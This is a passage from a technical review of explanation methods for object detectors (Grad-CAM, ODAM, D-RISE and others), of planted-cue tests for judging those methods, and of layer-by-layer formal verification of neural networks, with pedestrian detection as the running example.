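Grad-CAM has a more basic fault in detectors, which the worked example shows. If each column contains one person and *y* is the score of the box around the person on the left, the gradients in the right-hand column are zero because nothing there affects this box. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole map before multiplying them by the activations, so the legs on the right get a 2 and the legs on the left only 1.5. The heatmap is therefore brightest on the person on the right, who has no influence on the score.

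*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows the same effect in a real detector, where Grad-CAM highlighted every person in a photograph when it should have explained the detection of only one. Grad-CAM++, a later version that *FD-CAM* (2022) describes as a weighted average of the positive gradients, doesn't solve the problem because it still gives each channel a single weight for the whole image.

### ODAM

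Zhao and Chan's solution is to leave out the averaging. ODAM gives every cell of every map its own weight:

*H* = ReLU( Σ Φ(∂*Y*/∂*A*ₖ) ∘ *A*ₖ )

Here ∘ means multiplying cell by cell, and Φ smooths the gradients slightly, over a distance that depends on the object's size. Without smoothing, the worked example gives 2 × 4 = 8 for the legs on the left and zero everywhere else, since the bollard's −4 disappears. The heatmap now covers only the person in the box.

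*Y* can be the class score or any of the four numbers that place the box, so each edge can have its own heatmap. In FCOS, the main detector in the study, the heatmap for an edge shows which parts of the image push that edge outwards. Zhao and Chan used these heatmaps to examine surfboard boxes that extended too far to the right. The heatmap for the right edge highlighted a person's leg in one photograph and the horizon in another. A class heatmap would have done little to help find either error.

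### D-RISE

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach, without looking inside the network. Its method, D-RISE, extends a technique for classifiers introduced in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). D-RISE masks random parts of the image thousands of times and records how closely the detector's output still matches the original detection.

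Each mask starts as a grid of 16×16 cells, and each cell has an even chance of staying visible. The software enlarges the grid to cover the image, blurs its edges and shifts it by a random amount. After running the detector on the masked image, it searches all the candidate boxes for the one most similar to the original detection:

similarity = overlap × class similarity × objectness

The overlap is intersection over union. The class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities. Objectness, used only for detectors that output it, is the probability that the box contains any object. The heatmap is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

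For example, a mask that hides a pedestrian's legs might leave a box with an overlap of 0.6, a class similarity of 1 and an objectness of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. A mask that hides only a hedge might score 0.95 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Pixels left visible by the second mask therefore gain more than those left visible by the first. Over 5,000 masks, the legs become brighter than the hedge in the heatmap.

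D-RISE's similarity score includes box overlap, so one heatmap covers both the class and the position and can't separate them as ODAM does. However, in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes on an ultrasound image with only one nodule, and D-RISE was the only method tested that explained the correct and the incorrect box separately.

D-RISE is slow, at 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on the hardware used. It also shares the missingness bias of other masking methods.

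Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps of all detections in each COCO class. For people, the upper body was brighter than the rest. This doesn't fit a general reliance on legs, but a detector trained on street scenes may have learned something else.

### How the two methods compare

Zhao and Chan used FCOS to compare the methods. The first five rows of the table come from COCO, and the last comes from CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes. For that last row, users saw a heatmap and had to draw a box around the person whose detection it explained.

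| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score left while replacing the brightest pixels first (lower is better) | 92.79 | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Score gained while adding the brightest pixels first (higher is better) | 36.78 | 43.35 | 50.33 |
| Brightest point is inside the object's box | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Share of the heatmap's total inside the box | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
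| Share of the total on objects that falls in other objects' boxes | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |
| Users who picked the right person | 14.2% | 60.7% | 94.0% |

ODAM is clearly better than D-RISE at showing which object a box belongs to, and it is much faster, at about 2 milliseconds per detection. But it is hardly better on the first measure, which tests whether the bright pixels matter to the detector.

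Location-based measures assume that a detector should use the object itself. If a detector relies on the kerb to find pedestrians, an accurate heatmap is bright on the kerb and gets a low score. The results also vary with the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's brightest point was inside the box for 96.6% of YOLOv3's detections, against 82.6% here.

The difference was much larger on CrowdHuman, where D-RISE's brightest point was inside the right box only 1.5% of the time and ODAM's 95.5%. Zhao and Chan explain that class probabilities give D-RISE little information when there are few classes. If a detector has only one class and outputs a single probability for it, the cosine similarity in D-RISE's formula is always 1, whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.1. Unless the detector also outputs an objectness value, D-RISE can't measure a loss of confidence. Anyone using it on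 a detector that finds only pedestrians would need to include the confidence score in the formula.

Another limitation matters more for safety. In their main comparison, Zhao and Chan used only objects whose predicted box overlapped the labelled one by more than 0.9. This excludes a half-hidden pedestrian with a badly placed box and a score just above the cut-off, so the figures don't show how reliable either method is for such pedestrians.

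Better evidence that ODAM's heatmaps distinguish people comes from using them inside a detector. Zhao and Chan changed non-maximum suppression to keep two heavily overlapping boxes if their heatmaps are very different. They also retrained the detector to produce more distinct heatmaps. With both changes, FCOS detected 75.1% of the people whose boxes overlap another person's by more than half, up from 61.6%. Retraining alone raised the share to 65.3%, so most of the gain came from comparing heatmaps. The overall miss rate, which also takes false alarms into account, fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%.

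### The layer and the size of the pedestrian

Every convolutional layer can produce its own heatmap of the same detection. *Grad-CAM* finds that heatmaps from shallower layers, whose channels respond to local patterns such as edges, locate objects progressively less well. Zhao and Chan obtained smoother and more concentrated heatmaps from the later stages of two detectors. A smoother heatmap isn't necessarily more accurate, because each heatmap describes how one layer's values affect the score, and a dependence spread over many edge channels in an early layer may be concentrated in a few cells in a later one.

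Deep layers also have coarse maps. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for VGG16 have 14×14 cells, and software enlarges them to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells. In one of the paper's photographs, the heatmap misses some bicycles, probably because they are too thin for such a coarse grid.

Enlarging a heatmap to the size of the image can mislead an engineer about which part of a distant pedestrian the detector relies on. Suppose each cell covers 32 pixels, and a pedestrian 50 pixels tall extends from row 10 of the image to row 60. The nearest cells are centred on rows 16 and 48. If the lower cell has the highest value, the enlarged heatmap peaks at row 48, about three quarters of the way down her body, and the detector seems to be relying on her knees. If she stood 16 pixels lower and the same cell still had the highest value, the peak would be near her hips. In both cases the grid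 determines where the peak appears on her body. The cell's value also depends on a much wider area of the image than the 32 pixels it covers.

A detector that crops each proposed region can make a feature map's low resolution harder to notice. Faster R-CNN resamples every region to a fixed grid, 7×7 in Zhao and Chan's tests. If each cell of the original feature map is 16 pixels tall, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall spans about three rows, and the seven rows of the heatmap contain no more detail than those three. Many detectors reduce the problem by using finer feature maps for small objects. With cells 8 pixels tall, the same pedestrian spans about six rows, which may be enough to tell the legs from the head.

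D-RISE avoids the detector's grid but builds its masks on another one. In an image 1,600 pixels wide and 800 high, each cell of a 16×16 grid is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, large enough to hide the whole pedestrian. Shifting the masks randomly recovers some detail, but the heatmap can still hardly separate her legs from her head. Petsiuk and colleagues sometimes used a 30×30 grid, which produces more speckles unless the number of masks also increases.

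### Newer methods and transformers

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, review the methods for detectors and find that research on them is still limited compared with research on classifiers. Some methods work only with detectors that first propose regions, and others work only with detectors that don't. ODAM and D-RISE are still standard points of comparison in 2026.

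Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, object that any heatmap calculated after the detection may misrepresent what the detector did. They build the explanation into the detector instead. For each class, their detector learns a prototype, a vector that represents the typical features of the class. At every position it compares the local features *z* with the prototype *p*:

class score = σ( *z* · *p* + *b* )

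where *b* is a constant and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. These scores decide the class of each box, and they also form the heatmap, so no extra runs or gradients are necessary. Accuracy rose by between 1.6% and 4.8% on three collections of dark or foggy photographs.

The heatmap in this design describes a real step of the calculation, but only the last one. It shows where the features match "person", not which pixels produced those features. It covers the whole class rather than a single box, so two neighbouring pedestrians share one heatmap, and it leaves out the box's position. Since training rewards prototypes that respond inside the labelled boxes, a heatmap that stays on the person is partly a result of that training.

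*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve the output when distorted or blurred content replaces the rest. Sufficiency differs from sensitivity. If a detector can find a person from either the head or the legs, either part is sufficient, and a small mask over the head doesn't mean that the legs are useless. The same procedure often found different regions for a vision transformer and a convolutional network, although it preserved their outputs about equally well. The paper tests classifiers and other image encoders, not detectors, but the method needs only an output with a gradient, so it could in principle be applied to the score of a detected box.

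Whether a method carries over to a transformer-based detector depends mainly on what it needs from the network:

| Method | What it needs | Use with transformer-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Feature maps on a grid | Possible where such maps exist, but not designed for single boxes |
| ODAM | Feature maps and gradients | Shown on DETR |
| D-RISE | Boxes and scores only | Should carry over unchanged |
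| PIEDet | A detector trained with prototypes | Designed for detectors that classify every grid position |

DETR still begins with a convolutional network, and Zhao and Chan took the feature maps from there. Their heatmaps for DETR were brighter at the extremities of objects than those for purely convolutional detectors. DETR also has attention weights, which describe how strongly each position draws on the others. These can be displayed as a heatmap, but a high weight shows only that information was gathered from a position, not that the output depended on it. In one photograph, the attention around a remote control covered much of its surroundings, while ODAM indicated that the class score depended on less of that area.

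### Reading a heatmap of one detection

If an ODAM heatmap is bright over the legs of a detected pedestrian, it supports the claim that, in this photograph and at this layer, the cells over her legs were active and slightly higher values there would have raised the score of her box. A similar D-RISE heatmap would support the claim that the detector reproduced her box better when her legs were visible.

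Neither result shows that the detector would miss her without her legs. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its brightest point is always the same colour. If hiding the legs would lower one person's score from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.9 to 0.2, the two heatmaps could look identical. The detector might also be able to detect her from her head alone. A learned weakness is a pattern across many images, so a single heatmap can suggest one but can't establish it.

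Missed pedestrians are even harder to explain because the detector returns no box for them. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods then have no output to start from. This is true of the final output, but the detector may have produced a suitable box and discarded it because its score was too low (0.45, for example) or because it overlapped another box. An engineer with access to the discarded boxes could apply ODAM to that one, but not if the detector produced no box near the person.

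D-RISE can explain a missed object because its target can be a hand-drawn box. In each masked image, it finds the candidate detection most similar to that box. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this on a backpack that the detector had missed, and the heatmap was bright on the straps. They suggest that the detector had recognised useful features but lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A heatmap with no clear bright region would suggest that the detector had never learned the features.

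This reading can be wrong in a crowd. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian who stands behind one it finds, and their boxes overlap by 0.4. Whenever the person in front is visible, that person's box has a similarity of up to 0.4 to the box drawn around the missed pedestrian. The heatmap is then bright on the person in front, even if the detector did not respond to the person behind at all. Rescaling can also mislead, because it can make a change in similarity from 0.01 to 0.02 look as bright as one from 0.1 to 0.9.

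If a parked car hides the pedestrian's legs, the heatmap can't highlight them. At most, it shows that the detector made some use of her head and shoulders. *Grad-CAM* describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight whatever lowers the score. Applied cell by cell to a discarded candidate, it might highlight the car. But the car could lower the score either because it hides her legs or because few training images showed people next to cars. To separate these explanations, researchers need a photograph of her beside the same car with her legs in view.

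## Tests on models with a planted weakness

When a heatmap for an ordinary detector is bright on a pedestrian's legs, nobody knows whether the detector actually relies on them. If a method finds no weakness, the detector may have none or the method may have missed it. Researchers therefore test methods on networks in which they have planted a weakness. They add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, train a network on them and confirm that it relies on the cue. Then they check whether the method, or a person using it, finds the cue.

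### How to plant a weakness

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful version of this test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their classifiers estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the training images of children before puberty, so that the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones.

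To confirm that it had done so, they took X-rays that had no tag and that the network had assigned to other groups. They then added the tag and measured

reliance score = share of these images that the network now labels "pre-puberty"

The score is the share of X-rays for which the network's answer changes, so 180 out of 200 gives 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as reliant only if it scored above 0.85. Without this check, a heatmap that didn't highlight the tag might be correct, because a network can learn to use the bones even when the tag is present throughout training.

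They also trained clean networks, which scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. If a method highlights the tag in both kinds of network, its result doesn't depend on what the network learned.

### Networks with random weights

An older and cruder test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, though it could only guess on new images.

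The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Such heatmaps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects.

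Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave a mixed result. A row of four pixels shows why:

```
                  pixels         gradient        product
trained weights   0  0  9  9     2 -1  3  1      0  0  27  9
random weights    0  0  9  9    -1  4 -2  1      0  0 -18  9
```

Black pixels give zero whatever the weights are, so both products have the outline of the object. If the software displays absolute values, the third pixel is the brightest in both rows, and only the signs show that the two networks differ. In the real experiment, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original heatmap, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

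*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good heatmap should depend on the weights, but argues that a method can fail the weight check for other reasons. Ignoring the signs of the heatmap values can distort the comparison, and some methods seem to fail because of the chosen task. If every image shows a white digit on black, for example, many methods will highlight the digit whatever the network has learned. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its own masking methods pass the weight check. They also pass a test in which researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on the altered images. The new classifiers should be less accurate.

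*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, still asks researchers to report at least one of the 2018 checks. But the weight check is a low standard. A program that used the weights only to generate random speckles would pass, because new weights would produce new speckles.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a weakness similar to the cow on grass. They pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal as the animal they had been paired with in training, so it had learned the backgrounds, though it may have learned the animals as well. Testing it on pictures of birds against bamboo would show which it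 relied on more.

The researchers then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that covers the background but not the animal. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.1.

With a more lenient target, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. That target is the ideal map multiplied by the method's own heatmap of the empty background, so a high score mainly shows that adding an animal changed the rest of the heatmap very little. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the lenient target and 0.075 on the ideal one. The evidence that heatmaps can reveal a planted background is reasonable for 13 of the methods and weak for the other two.

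In the same paper, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. With heatmaps from the plain gradient or from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the photograph, the median was 3 for both networks.

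Most participants noticed that the heatmaps of the background-reliant network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty networks more firmly, such as one with random weights in its last layer, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. That clue is missing when a network has a learned weakness, because its predictions on ordinary images are mostly right.

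### When nobody suspects the cue

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether heatmaps help an engineer who doesn't know that there is a cue. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Besides the tag, they planted a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background. The table gives some of their similarity scores for the tag, with heatmaps from the plain gradient:

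| Heatmaps compared | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tag in the image, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Clean network, tag in the image, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Reliant network with clean network, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.42 |

When the tag is in the image, the heatmaps of both the reliant and the clean network match the ideal map moderately well. In the dog photographs, the clean network's heatmaps match it better. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a heatmap could easily reject a clean network.

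The last row covers the case where an engineer has only ordinary images, without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in this case, but their numbers don't quite establish that. By their rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the two networks produced rather different heatmaps on the X-rays. It would be useful to compare two clean networks trained from different starting weights, to show how much heatmaps vary when neither network has a planted weakness.

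None of the heatmap methods detected the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines with examples, also missed it. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But it can't reveal a concept that nobody thinks to test.

The researchers then gave 200 people one of three kinds of explanation, or none, for a dog classifier. They warned half of the groups that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table shows the median willingness to recommend the network, again from 1 to 5:

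| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the reliant network. Heatmaps had some value, because without a warning they lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 means participants were undecided, and a company would probably not withdraw a product for that reason. The influential training images made participants equally undecided about sound and faulty networks.

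Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a similar pattern from tests with users. Heatmap methods were good enough to identify biases in simple situations but of little use for understanding networks in complex ones. A street with parked cars, shop windows and a half-hidden pedestrian is a complex situation, unlike a bird against the sky.

### What heatmaps can still do

Adebayo and colleagues do allow one use for heatmaps, confirming a visible cue that an engineer already suspects. The engineer has to choose images that contain the cue and calculate the heatmap for the class it accompanies. For the hand X-rays, that means an image with a tag and a heatmap for "pre-puberty".

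This role is modest, because an engineer who suspects the tag can add it to other X-rays and count how many answers change. The researchers confirmed the weakness this way. The count measures reliance directly and doesn't produce the false alarms in the table.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defend heatmaps more strongly, arguing that they contain information about unknown cues even when people can't see it. For each of three planted cues (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They made heatmaps with Integrated Gradients and trained another program to tell from a single heatmap whether the network relied on the cue. They trained this program on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30.

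Guessing would be right half the time. The program was right for 72% to 83% of the heatmaps on one set of images, depending on the cue, and for at least 99% on another. On the second set, it did almost as well with images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the cue. A person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. So a planted cue can consistently alter heatmaps, even for images that don't contain it.

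However, the program had a large advantage because it learned from 70 networks with exactly the weakness it later had to recognise. An engineer usually has one detector and no list of its weaknesses. The result shows that information about the weakness is present, but an engineer would still need a way to extract it without knowing the cue.

Cardozo and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the similarity scores. In a toy version of the task, heatmaps of noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the scale evidently depends on how researchers prepare the images. Small differences, such as 0.71 versus 0.76, therefore mean little.

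*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the planted-cue test with several methods and found that they differ in quality. A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input and squares the result did better than the plain version. The ranking agreed with the paper's other tests of whether the heatmaps match what the network computes.

### Searching the training images

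A cue can cause an error by being absent, and then no heatmap of the test image can show it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cue in the training images instead. They first measure how closely a training image *t* is related to a test image *s*:

similarity = cos( ∇*L*(*t*), ∇*L*(*s*) )

Here *L* is the loss, and its gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a training step that reduces the loss on *t* also reduces the loss on *s*. The researchers then calculate how the similarity would change with each pixel of *t*, which gives a heatmap of the training image.

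The training images of sheep had a red square planted in the corner, but those of cows did not. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted the animal. The new method identified training images of sheep with red squares as the most influential, and its heatmap highlighted the square.

The paper presents this as a shortcut that conventional heatmaps fail to expose, but the comparison is uneven. Bacha and George acknowledge that Grad-CAM could not have highlighted a square that was not in the image. A fairer test would apply Grad-CAM to a sheep image that contains the square, which it might well highlight.

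A separate experiment gives better evidence that the method finds relevant pixels. Bacha and George kept only the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in a training image, trained a small classifier for one more step on the masked image, and measured the change in loss on the related test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage remained clearly above zero until they kept 70% of the pixels.

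A detector that relies on legs misses people whose legs are out of view, which is the same kind of error the sheep classifier makes. A method that traced such a miss back to the legs of people in the training images could be useful, though the sheep experiment is a much simpler case.

### Deletion tests with trivial controls

Planting a weakness requires training a special network. To check a heatmap of an existing network, researchers can delete the highlighted region and see whether the network's score falls. But deleting any part of a photograph may lower the score, so the test needs a control.

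Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied this rule strictly. Their "detector" is a classifier in the terms used here, because it takes a whole photograph from a product review and estimates the probability that AI generated it, without drawing boxes. Its main part is a vision transformer.

They delete regions in the order the heatmap ranks them and average the fall from the starting score over all the steps. Suppose the score starts at 4 and drops to 3, 1 and 0 as they delete three regions. The falls are 1, 3 and 4, and their average is about 2.7. If a random ranking gives an average of 0.7 on the same photograph, the heatmap's advantage is about 2. A method passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average advantage over the best trivial control lies above zero.

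The trivial controls are a random map, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges, none of which uses the network. Kuturin and colleagues registered 28 implementations and benchmarked 18 of them, including the three controls. They used 200 photographs in which AI had changed one region and 60 that AI had generated completely. The table shows the average advantage over the random map for some of the methods and the other two controls, with passes in bold:

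| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | **+0.177** | **+0.106** |
| Occlusion (one region at a time) | **+0.176** | **+0.113** |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** |
| Integrated Gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.058 |
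| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 |

Of the 15 real methods, 12 passed on the edited photographs and 8 on the generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM passed on either set, although the original Grad-CAM had passed the sanity checks of 2018. A method's maps can evidently depend on the model's weights and still fail these tests, at least in a transformer, for which Grad-CAM was not designed.

Some of the twelve passes are narrow. Kuturin and colleagues used the random map as the control to beat, but on the edited photographs the centre blob, which always marks the middle of the image, scored slightly higher than the random map, at +0.037. The weakest method to pass scored +0.045, only 0.008 above the centre blob.

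The results also depended on the network. An earlier version of the detector judged 96 of 100 edited photographs to be real, and no map beat the random one on that version. When the score is already very low, deleting the right region can hardly lower it. Deletion tests have the same problem with missed pedestrians. If the detector gives a half-hidden person a score near zero, the test can't distinguish a good heatmap of that person from a bad one.

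The results also depend on how regions are deleted. Kuturin and colleagues blurred them, which may favour the occlusion method because it also works by blurring. In tests on the earlier version, replacing the regions with an average colour instead changed whether one family of methods did better or worse than the control. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' findings on mask colour.

Judging the maps by how well they located the edited regions would have given a different ranking. The edge map's peak lay inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs, more often than for any real method that could be scored on all 200. One method that passed the deletion test on both sets overlapped the edited regions less than the random map did. Kuturin and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and they did not test whether the maps help people.

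### How closely planted cues resemble real weaknesses

Planted cues are usually easier to find than weaknesses that networks learn on their own. The tag was small and visible, it had nothing to do with the bones, and the researchers kept only networks that relied on it heavily. In ordinary training data, a cue appears with the object some of the time, and the network may rely on it only slightly. A method that misses a strong planted cue will probably miss weaker ones of the same kind, and even one that finds the tag may miss them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also raises the concern that results may not carry over to practice, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

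Some weaknesses that nobody planted have no specific location in the image. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained scored 0.9999 out of 1 on its test photographs, largely because the real and generated images came in different file formats. The researchers exposed this shortcut by converting the generated images to the format of the real ones, which lowered the score to 0.7254. Like the blurred background, the shortcut left no single region for a heatmap to highlight.

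A sound pedestrian detector should make some use of legs, unlike a planted tag, which a sound network can ignore completely. The method therefore has to distinguish too much reliance on legs from a reasonable amount, which the experiments with tags and squares did not require.

The planted-cue experiments described here used classifiers, but researchers could build a similar test for a pedestrian detector. They would train several copies on street images that exclude people with hidden legs, and several more on images that include many such people. They would then count how many people each copy misses when masks cover the legs and when control masks are placed elsewhere. If the first group missed 70% of people with masked legs and the second missed 20%, while the control masks made little difference to either group, the researchers would have confirmed the planted weakness and measured its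 size.

The first method to test could be Burton and colleagues' measurement of lower-body channels. An analyst would repeat it on every copy without knowing which ones had the planted weakness. If the figures look the same for both kinds of copy, the measurement can't detect an undue focus on legs. If they differ consistently, the analyst should be able to pick out the copies that miss people behind parked cars.

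## What can be proved from hidden layers

The tests described so far run a network on a limited number of inputs, so they can miss a failure between two test cases. Formal verification aims to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a stated region. One early method searches the values in the hidden layers, which lie between the image and the output and include the feature maps. Other researchers have proved that explanations from one family of methods can be no better than guesses at how a network would respond to a changed input.

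### Searching a region layer by layer

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) wanted to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for an image and for every image close to it. The classifier fails this test if there is an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong although a person would see no relevant difference.

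The search starts with one image and one layer. The tool runs the image through the network, records the layer's activations and defines a region around them, for example by letting each selected activation rise or fall by up to 1. The method assumes that a person would want the same class for everything in the region. The tool then changes the activations in fixed steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. Each manipulation raises some of the selected activations by one step, lowers others and leaves the rest alone, so two activations allow 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 manipulations. The tool combines manipulations until it has covered the region, and checks the network's classification each time.

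If the predicted class never changes, the tool reports that the network is safe for this image at this layer and moves on to the next layer. The region searched there must cover the previous region, and the steps must be small enough that a series of them can reproduce each earlier step. The search therefore becomes finer with depth. If it reaches the output layer without finding a change of class, the tool finally reports "safe".

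If the answer does change, the tool works backwards from the altered activations to an image that would produce them. It discards combinations of activations that don't correspond to any image. In one test on traffic signs, the network recognised a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0 before the manipulation, but classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79 afterwards. This result is easy to trust because anyone can run the altered image and see the wrong answer.

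### What a "safe" verdict covers

A "safe" verdict is harder to interpret because the tool checks only some of the values in the region. Suppose an activation is 4, the region runs from 2 to 6, and the network outputs "person" unless the value lies between 2.3 and 2.7. With steps of 1, the tool checks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and finds no failure, but with steps of 0.5 it also checks 2.5 and finds one.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that classifies points as above or below a curve. In the input layer, the tool checked one point and its eight neighbours, found that all nine had the same class, and reported "safe", although the class changed elsewhere in the region. The search in the first hidden layer then found a change.

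They prove that the verdict covers the whole region if the steps are minimal, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between neighbouring checked points. But they acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. Pixel values are whole numbers, so steps of 1 in the input layer would leave no gaps. However, even with only three values per pixel, a small picture of a digit with 784 pixels has about 10³⁷⁴ combinations to check.

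*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later work can guarantee minimal steps when the network has a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose the correct class's lead over the next-highest class changes by at most 2 when an activation changes by 1. If the activation is checked in steps of 1, every value in between is within 0.5 of a checked value, so the leads at those two values differ by at most 1. If the lead is greater than 1 at every checked value, the class can't change anywhere in between.

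The guarantees in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) also need this condition. The method searches the visually prominent parts of the image instead of the hidden layers, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights. The search found a change of a few pixels that stopped the detector YOLO from recognising a traffic light correctly.

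The guarantee of Huang and colleagues applies to one trained network, one image, one region and, unless the steps are minimal, one set of manipulations. It also covers only whether the network's classification stays the same, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign would count as safe if it made the same mistake throughout the region.

### Which activations, and how far?

Layers in real networks are too large to search completely. Huang and colleagues let the tool change at most 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits. In VGG16, they searched 20,000 of the 3,211,264 activations in the second layer, or about 0.6%.

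In the first layer it searches, the tool picks the activations furthest from the layer's average. The rationale is that changing these activations is more likely to change the class, but this selection tends to exclude channels with activations near zero. If the average is 0.5, an activation of 0 is only 0.5 away, while an activation of 6 is 5.5 away. When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the channels that respond to legs may have activations near zero, so the search could leave out the channels that matter most.

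The tool also divides the selected activations into small groups and assumes that the groups are independent. If each of 150 activations can take two values, there are about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Checking thirty groups of five separately requires only 30 × 2⁵ = 960. But a search that relies on this assumption can miss a failure that needs changes in two groups at once. For example, a detector that can find a person from either the head or the legs may fail only when the activations for both change.

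Burton and colleagues consider these choices the method's main weakness as evidence for a safety case. The analysis is manageable only because it assumes which hidden features are relevant and how large a region to search, and it is unclear how those assumptions relate to the network's performance on the road. The results apply only to the chosen images, and Burton and colleagues saw no clear way to extend them to other inputs. They accept that the analysis is sound within its region, which is slightly generous because a failure can lie between two steps of the search.

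Results from 500 digit images show how much the choice of region matters. Huang and colleagues used a simpler version of the search, which changes the features in one fixed order:

| Most activations the search could change | Images with a misclassification found | Images without one |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| 150 | 79% | 21% |
| 450 | 98% | 2% |

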